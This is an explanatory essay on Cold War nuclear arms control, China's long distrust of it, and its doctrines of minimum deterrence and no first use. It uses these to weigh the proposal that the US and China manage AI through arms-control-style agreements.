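# Chinese views of Cold War arms control as a model for US–China relations on AI

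## The US–Soviet arms control model and China's place outside it

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to restrain their weapons or how they use them, through limits, bans, inspections or rules of conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union made many such agreements during the Cold War, and parts of this system lasted until February 2026, when the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. American writers and officials now often propose that the United States and China manage artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. China signed none of the US–Soviet treaties and held far fewer nuclear weapons than either signatory, and its officials have long distrusted arms control.

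The strategists who worked out arms control theory were not pacifists. The economist Thomas Schelling's essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005; first published in 1960) argued that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack was a way of improving one's own military position. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) similarly defines arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for.

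Some of this cooperation limits weapons. Some of it only lowers the chance of an accidental or unintended war, through hotlines or notices of missile launches, and leaves the weapons as they are. Specialists call that risk reduction. Both serve strategic stability, which in the US–Soviet sense means a state in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more. (Chinese officials also use the phrase for steady political relations.)

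### The Baruch Plan

The United States made its first arms control proposal when it was the only country with the bomb. Early in 1946, a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous parts of atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board deliberately left out enforcement because penalties would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, added penalties and insisted that no member of the UN Security Council could veto them.

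Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every activity that could lead to a weapon, and license and inspect other atomic activities. This would simplify inspection, because any plant that could lead to a weapon would be a violation if anyone else ran it. Most importantly, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system, including punishments, was working effectively.

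Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on possessing, making and using nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was meant to preserve the American atomic monopoly. At the end of the year ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

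Moscow's sincerity in raising this objection is doubtful. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, finds no sign that he or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. But Molotov's complaint described the timetable fairly. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was built, while every other country opened its mines and laboratories. Beijing later made a similar complaint about treaties that Moscow had helped to write.

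### From the hotline to New START

Efforts at international ownership made little progress after 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union instead reached narrower agreements one at a time, the first after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) signed in Geneva, set up a direct communications link for emergencies but did not limit any weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) describes the link's purpose as speeding up messages between the two governments and preventing an accidental nuclear war.

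Limits came nine years later, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in November 1969, produced two agreements in May 1972, whose terms the Arms Control Association summarises. The Interim Agreement limited the United States to 1,054 intercontinental missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. It also capped submarine launch tubes, but at levels higher than each side already had. The United States had 656 in service and was allowed 710, while the Soviet Union had 740 and was allowed 950. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads.

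The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to 100. The reasoning was that a country with good defences could strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, and shoot down the few that were fired back. Its rival would therefore feel pressure to fire before it lost the chance. Keeping both sides vulnerable removed some of that pressure.

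The more modest Incidents at Sea Agreement, from the same month, came after American and Soviet ships had been bumping each other and aircraft had been making threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required the two navies to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the quick negotiation (two sessions of nine days) to the fact that naval staffs did the talking and avoided political publicity.

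SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, never entered into force. The treaties that actually destroyed weapons came as the Cold War ended:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, with inspectors on site. This was the breakthrough in verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement.
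- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 brought each side down to 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspections, exchanges of data and satellite observation backed it up.
- New START, of 2010, set the limits at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

The Congressional Research Service concludes in its treaty catalogue that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, and that a good part of their value lay in keeping a channel of communication open. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. When it left the INF Treaty, it complained about Russian cheating and about the missiles of China, which the treaty did not bind. The Chinese scholar Jiang Tianjiao (2026) credits the treaties with preventing an endless arms race, but sees a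 central contradiction in the two powers' pursuit of stability and nuclear dominance at the same time.

### The conditions behind it

The most obvious condition for US–Soviet arms control was rough equality. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) dates SALT to the period after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in long-range nuclear forces. When one state is far ahead, it gets little in return for limiting itself, and the other would give up its chance to catch up by agreeing to limits.

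The United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other before they reached parity. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, cites an intelligence estimate from the Cuban crisis that Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Both governments looked for a way out of this vulnerability and eventually accepted that they had none. They also had weapons they could count, since a missile silo is a large fixed object that a satellite can photograph. In Kissinger and Allison's account, constraints emerged where each side could check what the other was doing.

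Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other will attack, each has a small reason to attack first. Each then has to allow for the other's having that reason, which raises its estimate of the danger and strengthens its own motive, and so on. A hotline helps because it lets a leader correct a false alarm. Missiles that can survive an attack help more, because they let a government wait to find out whether an attack is real before it responds.

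This way of thinking sometimes contradicts ordinary disarmament. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, pointed out that guarding against surprise attack can mean a treaty should allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker has to fire one at each to bring the expected survivors down to 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs two for each, or 800. If it owns 800, the attacker needs three for each, or 2,400. A first strike therefore just about works if both sides are limited to 200 missiles, but fails if both are limited to 400, because the attacker would need 800.

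### China's position

China shared none of this with the superpowers. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, the year after the hotline agreement. The American and Soviet arsenals together held more than 60,000 weapons at their height. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives China's estimated stockpile as about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. Even the later figure is well under half the number New START allowed each party to deploy, and the treaty did not count warheads in storage.

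Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, argues that the difference goes beyond numbers. For Washington and Moscow the main danger was Schelling's spiral. China's leaders, who faced American nuclear threats during the Korean War and decided in January 1955 to build a bomb, worried about coercion by a stronger power. They could not have disarmed the United States with a first strike, so the fear of surprise attack was mostly China's. China was also the more vulnerable side. Wu writes that Chinese strategists still doubt whether their forces would survive future American weapons and missile defences, and he urges Washington to accept that the two countries are vulnerable to each other, which implies that it has not. China also kept the number of its weapons secret. On Schelling's arithmetic that was a reasonable choice, because a government with a small force and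 a much stronger rival has good grounds either to hide what it has or to build more before it accepts a ceiling.

China has still taken part in some arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, though it had rejected the partial test ban of 1963 as a move against its nuclear programme. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that Beijing has always preferred treaties among many states and has consistently refused to cut its arsenal. China and the United States also have a weak counterpart to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their defence ministries agreed in January 1998 to consult on safety at sea.

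China's weakness is a good explanation for refusing numerical limits but a much poorer one for refusing risk reduction. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline in 1963, when it was still well behind the United States and years from parity. Wu regards limits on numbers as unrealistic while the gap remains so large, but thinks China should come round to risk reduction. In a longer article, *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) traces China's reluctance to a separate tradition that puts building capability ahead of reassuring rivals.

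### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons

The comparison rests more on the situation of the two countries than on the technology. Kissinger and Allison saw two rivals racing to develop something that might cause a catastrophe. They wrote in 2023 that no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated AI models. They thought Washington and Beijing might discover shared interests, as the United States and the Soviet Union had when both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Models at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models, and the chips and processing power used to train and run them are called compute, which is the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the chips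 used for training much as they track weapons-grade material. The United States already has export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese users, as well as their access to them. These controls come up in almost every Chinese discussion of the subject, and they make the starting point very different from that of SALT, when neither side was seeking missile parts from the other.

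Even advocates of the analogy think it is loose. Kissinger and Allison consider the differences at least as significant as the similarities: private companies lead the work on AI, the technology moves too fast for negotiations that last decades, and satellites cannot count software as they can count missile silos. McNamara adds that much of AI is easy to copy once somebody has paid for the original research, and that it has civilian uses nearly everywhere, so even agreeing on which dangers to restrict would be hard. Any two governments would face these difficulties, but China has another that comes from its own nuclear history and would remain even if software could be counted. Two equals built the arms control model, and China never considered itself one of them, so it is unclear what the model offers China.

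## Why China came to see arms control as protecting the superpowers' lead

The usual Chinese complaint about arms control is that it lets leading countries forbid others to catch up. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, quotes a Chinese description of it as "a tool for stronger nations to control weaker ones". Wu traces this belief largely to nuclear testing. As Beijing saw it, the superpowers ran all the tests they needed and then wrote treaties to restrict everyone else's. American documents show that Beijing was mostly right about the first of these treaties. The complaint is harder to reconcile with China's decision in the 1990s to sign two treaties of a kind it had attacked for years.

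### The decision to build the bomb

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and Matsu, small islands off the Chinese coast garrisoned by the government on Taiwan. Gallagher writes that Washington had pledged to defend the islands with nuclear weapons, and this came soon after American threats during the Korean War. Burr and Richelson (2000) write in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that Mao knew he would struggle to neutralise American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing. A second crisis over the islands in 1958 and the American deployment of nuclear weapons on Taiwan reinforced this view.

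Mao also wanted to avoid subordination to the Soviet Union, then his ally. Moscow helped plan a plutonium complex and promised a sample bomb, but the arrangement began to collapse in June 1959, before Moscow had delivered the bomb or any key components for the complex. China finished the work alone, despite Western export controls, which covered nuclear technology then as they cover chips now. In 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons, so both of the governments that built the Cold War arms control system had by then made such threats against China.

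### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Gallagher says Beijing disliked the shift in the talks from abolishing nuclear weapons to limiting them. It assumed the three powers wanted to protect their monopoly against China and France, which were both trying to build a bomb. Beijing could not object at the United Nations because Taiwan's government held the Chinese seat.

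The resulting 1963 treaty, known as the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The three signatories could therefore keep improving their weapons, while a newcomer that signed would have had to start with underground tests, which are harder to carry out. China's first test, on 16 October 1964, would have violated the treaty had China signed it. In its statement on the test, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to consolidate the three powers' monopoly and tie the hands of everyone else.

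President Kennedy had privately described the treaty in similar terms. The analysts Burr and Richelson, who studied declassified American records, report that he told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Averell Harriman, who would negotiate the treaty, wrote to Kennedy soon afterward that the two superpowers could together force China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

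The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China sign. In April the chiefs listed measures including propaganda, a naval blockade, sabotage by Taiwanese agents, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike. They thought overt force unrealistic, partly because a government that signed under duress might not keep its word. They also thought Soviet support would make force much more effective, and civilian officials spent the next few months seeking that support. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador over lunch in May. In July Kennedy instructed Harriman, by then in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme himself or accept American action.

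Khrushchev would not discuss a joint move against China. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because the countries without one always shouted the loudest. Acting against a fellow communist state would also have been very hard for him politically.

Bundy wrote in 1988 that all this had been talk rather than planning, and historians disagree about whether the "action" in Kennedy's instructions meant a military strike. But the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963, and the CIA studied dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams near the nuclear sites. Other officials thought the alarm was excessive. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded by October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, cites a State Department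 study from the same month, according to which a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory would have "direct military value" for China.

What Kennedy said about the test ban treaty matters more for China's complaint than the question of air strikes. He wanted the ban for several reasons, but he said the main one was to stop China. The evidence against Moscow is weaker, though Beijing described the superpowers as partners in a plot. The Soviet government had cut off nuclear aid to China, signed the test ban and, from August 1962, responded well to American proposals for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Beijing bitterly protested. But it refused every American approach about joint action against China.

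### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the demand to cut first

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 more openly divided countries into two groups. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals if they promised to negotiate toward disarmament, and all other members had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. China had tested early enough to join the first group, but it refused to sign, arguing that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. As late as 1978, its state news agency called the treaty a conspiracy by Moscow and Washington to keep their monopoly.

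China rejected this privilege on behalf of the states that lacked it because it was trying at the time to lead a coalition of radical Third World states against both superpowers, and accepting would have undercut that effort. It still followed part of the treaty without signing it. Gallagher notes that China offered other developing countries peaceful nuclear cooperation but no help in acquiring weapons, since it recognised that the spread of weapons would make abolishing them harder.

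The People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. In its first speech there on disarmament, it argued that the two countries with the most weapons should disarm first, beginning with a pledge never to be the first to use them. In 1982, when the arms race was near its peak, China made a specific offer. If the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop as well and join negotiations on further reductions. Chinese officials called this "three stops and one reduction".

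The stronger side would give something up first and general obligations would come later, an order that resembles Gromyko's 1946 counterproposal to the Baruch Plan. China had a good argument, because half of the superpowers' arsenals at their height would still have been about 30,000 weapons, more than a hundred times what China had even in 2015. Beijing also had very little to lose by making the offer as long as nobody expected the superpowers to accept it.

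China's condition for joining talks became vaguer as the superpowers came closer to meeting it. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, point out that by 1988 China was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead of a 50 per cent cut. Real cuts had become likely by then, a year after the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles and three years before START. Gill and Medeiros also thought in 2000 that China might add conditions about the quality of weapons. These changes are consistent with China fearing that it would be drawn into talks too early, but also with it never intending to join them.

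### Joining the NPT in 1992

China took well over a decade to abandon its old position on the NPT. The shift began in the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping made economic growth the national priority and judged a large war unlikely in the near future. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, in 1984 and the NPT in 1992.

China gave up no warheads by joining the NPT, but it did give up some freedom to sell nuclear technology. Gallagher lists Chinese exports of nuclear power plants to Pakistan, small research reactors to Iran and heavy water to India. But the NPT permits peaceful nuclear trade under inspection, and China defended its dealings with Iran on that ground. China made its biggest concessions later, under direct American pressure. In 1997 it promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, giving up the sale of two power reactors and a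 plant that would have helped Iran enrich uranium. In return, Washington put into effect a nuclear cooperation agreement that had been dormant since 1985.

Accounts differ on how much commerce influenced China's decisions. Gallagher writes that China's nuclear industry was eager for the country to join the NPT because Washington had made membership a condition of the 1985 agreement. The Chinese officials whom Gill and Medeiros interviewed in 1999 said that the industry had not pushed hard for that agreement, since it could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. They said that Beijing gave up the Iranian deals to improve relations with Washington.

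China's view of the treaty had changed for other reasons too. Many developing countries had signed it during the 1980s, so Beijing could no longer claim to speak for them. Beijing had also begun to worry about an Indian bomb. And the superpowers had started to disarm. In addition to the treaties on missiles, Washington and Moscow announced in 1991 that they would bring home their land- and sea-based tactical nuclear weapons, including the American ones in South Korea and on ships in the Pacific.

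### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, required much more of China. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons. When the United States stopped testing in 1992, China was partway through a series of underground tests of smaller, lighter warheads. It needed these to replace its silo-based liquid-fuelled missiles with mobile solid-fuelled ones that would be harder to destroy.

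In June 1993, Chinese weapons experts were still telling visitors that the United States and Russia should act first. They told a delegation from NRDC, an American environmental organisation, that the two countries should stop nuclear testing and cut their arsenals further without making either step depend on China. In October the Chinese government nevertheless promised to help conclude a test-ban treaty by 1996.

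When negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, China asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasts for large engineering works. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reports that most countries without nuclear weapons wanted no such exceptions. France and Britain also sought an exception, to keep the right to hold safety tests in exceptional circumstances. The institute also reported that each nuclear power had a strategy for protecting its own arsenal from the treaty.

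China kept testing while it negotiated, carrying out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its historical rate. Early in June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more, and soon afterward it made most of its concessions. Over the final year it dropped its demands for an exemption for peaceful explosions and a linked agreement on no first use. It also accepted that states could use their own satellites and sensors to justify a request for an inspection, although only a few countries had good equipment of this kind.

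China did not compromise on when the test ban treaty would take effect. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report on the Chinese delegation's work, says that China insisted that every country capable of testing join first, meaning the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. China signed in September 1996, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### Learning or adaptation?

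Scholars have argued about this decision ever since. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether it reflected learning or adaptation. Learning would mean that Chinese officials had come to believe that cooperation with rivals could make China safer. Adaptation would mean that they still wanted relative power and had found that they could gain it by cooperating, without giving up much.

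The learning explanation had some support. As Gallagher recounts, Johnston found that China had acquired a community of arms control experts with ties to the same foreign groups that had influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Johnston thought power politics would have more influence on China's decisions. On evidence up to the autumn of 1995, he predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image. He also predicted that it would not commit itself to a test ban in 1996 if that limited its weapons, but China signed one within a year.

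Johnston's mistake does little to support the learning explanation. The experts were divided. Many in the weapons laboratories and the military argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign, while the Foreign Ministry led those in favor. The Carnegie Endowment says the ministry lacked deep technical expertise and assigned work to arms control institutes around the country, so specialists certainly had access. But according to Gill and Medeiros, who reconstructed the debate from interviews, the arguments that prevailed concerned China's standing as a great power, a peaceful setting for economic growth and the prospect of further American and Russian cuts. They found no sign that the leadership had adopted a more cooperative idea of security.

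China's concern for its image explains the timing better. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid over China's tests, and people had protested at Chinese embassies in the Central Asian countries near the test site. The developing countries China claimed to champion overwhelmingly wanted the treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that the UN General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to 3, with only India, Bhutan and Libya against, so China would have been in a small minority if it had refused to sign.

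Gallagher offers another explanation, that the superpowers had changed more than China had. In her judgement, they had essentially met the conditions China set in 1982 by 1996, and Chinese officials concluded that they could deter an attack without more tests. This explanation takes China's stated position seriously and fits its decision to stop testing, but it fits less well with China's failure to join negotiations on reducing arsenals, which it had also promised to do.

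The adaptation argument now depends on how much China gave up by signing the treaty. If China had nearly finished its programme, it gave up little by signing in 1996, and Johnston was wrong only about the date. Gill and Medeiros take this possibility seriously. A US congressional committee alleged in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs, and Beijing replied that it had mastered the miniaturisation of warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. If either claim is right, China needed fewer tests than outsiders supposed. However, experts from China's weapons laboratory and military said that stopping early hurt China more than any other nuclear power. They had an interest in saying so, but the test counts support them. Most plausibly, China hurried through the tests it needed most and gave up others it wanted, under pressure that made delay damaging.

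### When a treaty held China back

The test ban is the strongest example in support of the Chinese complaint. By Gallagher's count, the United States had conducted 1,030 tests by 1996, the Soviet Union and Russia 715, France 210, China 46 and Britain 45, though Britain also received American data. (Wu gives 1,050 for the United States and 45 for China.) A country that has run few tests has less data to use when it alters a warhead or checks whether an old one still works. China also had weaker computers and less money for inspecting its stockpile. Wu concludes that the treaty locked China's programme in at a low technical level, especially in reliability and new designs. The treaty probably kept China from developing a warhead small enough for several to fit on one long-range missile, which the other four nuclear powers had already done.

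Even here the handicap was limited, because a test ban restricts the design of warheads but not their number. China's stockpile more than doubled in the decade to 2025.

The complaint that arms control protected the superpowers' lead fits the other treaties less well. The 1963 test ban was aimed at China but did not stop it, because China stayed out and tested a bomb fifteen months later. The NPT did create a permanent hierarchy, with five privileged places that India cannot join. China called the treaty discriminatory for more than twenty years, but has benefited from the discrimination since it took one of those places in 1992.

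China also gained from agreements it never signed. The ABM Treaty, by limiting American missile defences, made it more likely that some of China's few missiles would get through. When President Clinton decided in September 2000 not to build a defence that exceeded the treaty's limits, one of his reasons was that Russia and China might respond with more missiles. American critics call this free-riding. The charge is fair for the ABM Treaty and the superpowers' cuts, from which China benefited without giving anything up, but not for the test ban.

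A treaty that limits weapons or defences the leading countries already have tends to help China, while one that limits an activity followers need in order to catch up, such as testing, favours countries that no longer need it. When China demands that the largest powers cut first, it is asking for the first kind of treaty.

China's experience after 1996 gave it a separate reason for distrust. It had hoped to work with American laboratories on keeping warheads reliable without explosions, but Congress opposed nuclear cooperation with China. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US Senate then voted against ratifying the test ban. The United States left the ABM Treaty three years later. Gallagher thinks Chinese officials learned from this that an American president could sign an agreement and then fail to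 get it through Congress, or that the next president could abandon it. A treaty with equal terms would not resolve this doubt about whether Washington keeps its agreements.

China has nevertheless stood by the test ban. It has promised to ratify the treaty once the United States does. In *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security* (2017), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged other governments to support it. Peach (2026), writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that in October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing. China has conducted far fewer tests than the United States and would probably learn more from new ones. Its 2025 white paper on arms control still called for upholding the ban, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports.

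## Minimum deterrence and no first use

China's demand that the strongest powers cut first fits the way it planned its own nuclear force. From 1964 its leaders said they wanted only enough weapons to hit back after a nuclear attack, and they promised never to use them first. Specialists usually call these policies minimum deterrence and no first use. Neither requires China to match another country's arsenal or disclose the size of its own.

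### The statement of October 1964

The Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) promised in the statement announcing its first nuclear test that China would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It called the atom bomb a "paper tiger", Mao's phrase for something less dangerous than it looks, and said that people rather than weapons decide wars. It said it was building the bomb to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and to protect China against an American attack.

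China also proposed a summit of all countries to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. As a first step, the nuclear powers and any country about to become one would promise not to use these weapons against countries without them or against each other. The proposal included no inspections or limits on the number of weapons. Beijing treated willingness to make such a promise as the test of sincerity, and asked why anyone should trust governments with huge arsenals that would not do even that.

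China gave up very little when it pledged no first use. Fravel and Medeiros write in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* that China had no missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s. But it has kept the pledge since then, while building missiles that can reach both cities.

### How few weapons are enough

Mao saw nuclear weapons mainly as protection against bullying. In 1958 he told the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, that other countries would say China did not count if it had no bomb, so it should "build a few". A few months after China's first nuclear test, he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want too many bombs because it would have no use for them. He also reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six bombs nobody could bomb his cities, though this figure comes from Richard Nixon's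 memoirs and is weak evidence.

In 1978, while China was developing its first intercontinental missile, Deng Xiaoping set the guideline for strategic weapons as "few but capable". He told Chile's foreign minister the same year that China would stop developing them once it had the power to counterattack. In 1983 he told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "suffer some retaliation". In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister the following year, said that China did not need to match the enemy's numbers. He said its missiles had to survive a surprise attack, work reliably and take less time to prepare, while accuracy could be improved later.

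None of these men said how much retaliation was enough. Fravel and Medeiros infer that the men thought the prospect of fairly little damage would deter a rival, since they always asked for a small force.

The Chinese government first officially described its nuclear strategy in a 2006 defence white paper. According to *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015), the white paper named two principles, counterattack in self-defence and limited development, and said that China wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force. Deng had said something similar in 1978.

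China's arsenal may also have stayed small because the armed forces could not plan a bigger one. Military research nearly stopped during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, and the missile force did not open an office to study strategy until 1978. China had about 75 warheads ten years after its first test and perhaps 151 in 1985, roughly half as many as Britain or France. Crews had to roll most of the missiles out of caves, erect them and fuel them before launch. The only missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the 1990s.

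Fravel and Medeiros point out that China had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal than it built. It also kept the force small in the 1980s, when its research institutes were working again and the Soviet army on its border was much stronger than the Chinese army. This restraint is better evidence of what the leaders believed than their remarks to visitors. It does not show that the force worked as a deterrent, and Moscow threatened China in 1969 even though China already had the bomb.

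### Minimum deterrence and assured retaliation

Minimum deterrence means keeping only enough nuclear weapons to make some retaliation credible after an attack. Most outside specialists have used this term for China's policy. Fravel and Medeiros prefer "assured retaliation", which means that enough weapons would survive a first strike to do the attacker unacceptable damage.

When a rival improves its forces, a government that thinks the mere existence of a few bombs will deter an attack can leave its arsenal alone, but one that wants a certain number of warheads to reach their targets has to hide its weapons better or build more of them. Until then, the two views look the same. Deng was closer to the second view when he said in 1981 that China would have more nuclear weapons if the superpowers had more.

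Chinese experts use several other names for China's nuclear strategy. Cunningham and Fravel list "counter nuclear coercion", from the arms control specialist Li Bin, and "a type of minimum deterrence", from Shen Dingli and Yao Yunzhu. Cunningham and Fravel think these labels describe basically the same strategy but imply different numbers of surviving weapons. Li's term comes from Mao's worry about blackmail, so it describes what the weapons are for and leaves the number open. Wu's term, "first-strike uncertainty", sets the lowest requirement for the force. Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that a rival only has to lack confidence that its first strike would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, though the uncertainty has to be high enough.

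### The retaliation arithmetic

A simple formula makes these differences easier to see:

weapons that arrive = N × s × p

The number of warheads that would get through in retaliation is N × s × p, where N is the number that can reach the attacker, s is the share of those that survives a first strike, and p is the share of the survivors that gets through missile defences. Suppose China has 250 warheads that can reach the attacker, a tenth of them survive, and half of those get through. About 12 warheads would then get through (250 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 12.5).

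The table below varies s and p, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real force. The fifth column gives the chance that no warheads arrive, if the fate of each is independent of the others. The last column gives the number of warheads China would need to get back to an average of 12.5 arriving.

| Case | s | p | Warheads that arrive, out of 250 | Chance that none arrives | Warheads needed to restore 12.5 |
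|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | under 0.001% | 250 |
| Better missile defence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6% | 625 |
| Disclosed locations | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% | 1,250 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 37% | 3,125 |

In the worst case, an average of one warhead would reach the attacker, giving a 63 per cent chance of at least one hit. Few leaders would risk a city on those odds, which is the argument for relying on first-strike uncertainty, but they fall far short of assured retaliation because China's retaliation would fail more than a third of the time.

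Assuming independence makes China's ability to retaliate look more reliable than it is. If the United States found a way to track mobile launchers, it would probably find nearly all of them at once, so the same average would come with a much larger chance that retaliation fails completely. The figure of 250 warheads is also generous, because it is close to China's whole stockpile in 2015, and Cunningham and Fravel estimated that year that only about 83 warheads could reach the United States. With the same shares as in the starting case, about four of those would arrive.

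Secrecy enters the formula through s. Publishing the total number of missiles would help an attacker even without their locations, because an attacker that has found 20 missiles needs to know whether there are 20 or 30. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, calls the protection gained by keeping the total secret "quantitative ambiguity". China had little else to rely on in the 1980s, when its arsenal was very small and could hardly have survived an attack. As American detection improved, ambiguity was no longer enough, and China turned to mobile land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles.

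### Wu's survivability model

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's force against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China has set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

The formula above assumes survival, while Wu's model estimates how well China's weapons would have performed in an actual exchange. The results suggest that China had not achieved assured retaliation by 2010, although Fravel and Medeiros were using the term that year to describe the aim of its strategy.

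Wu's explanation is that Chinese leaders had other priorities. *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the model, attributes the result to China's emphasis on the nuclear taboo (the strong feeling against using nuclear weapons at all) and to its putting political control ahead of survivability. For example, keeping warheads away from missiles makes an unauthorised launch much harder but gives an attacker more time to destroy them separately.

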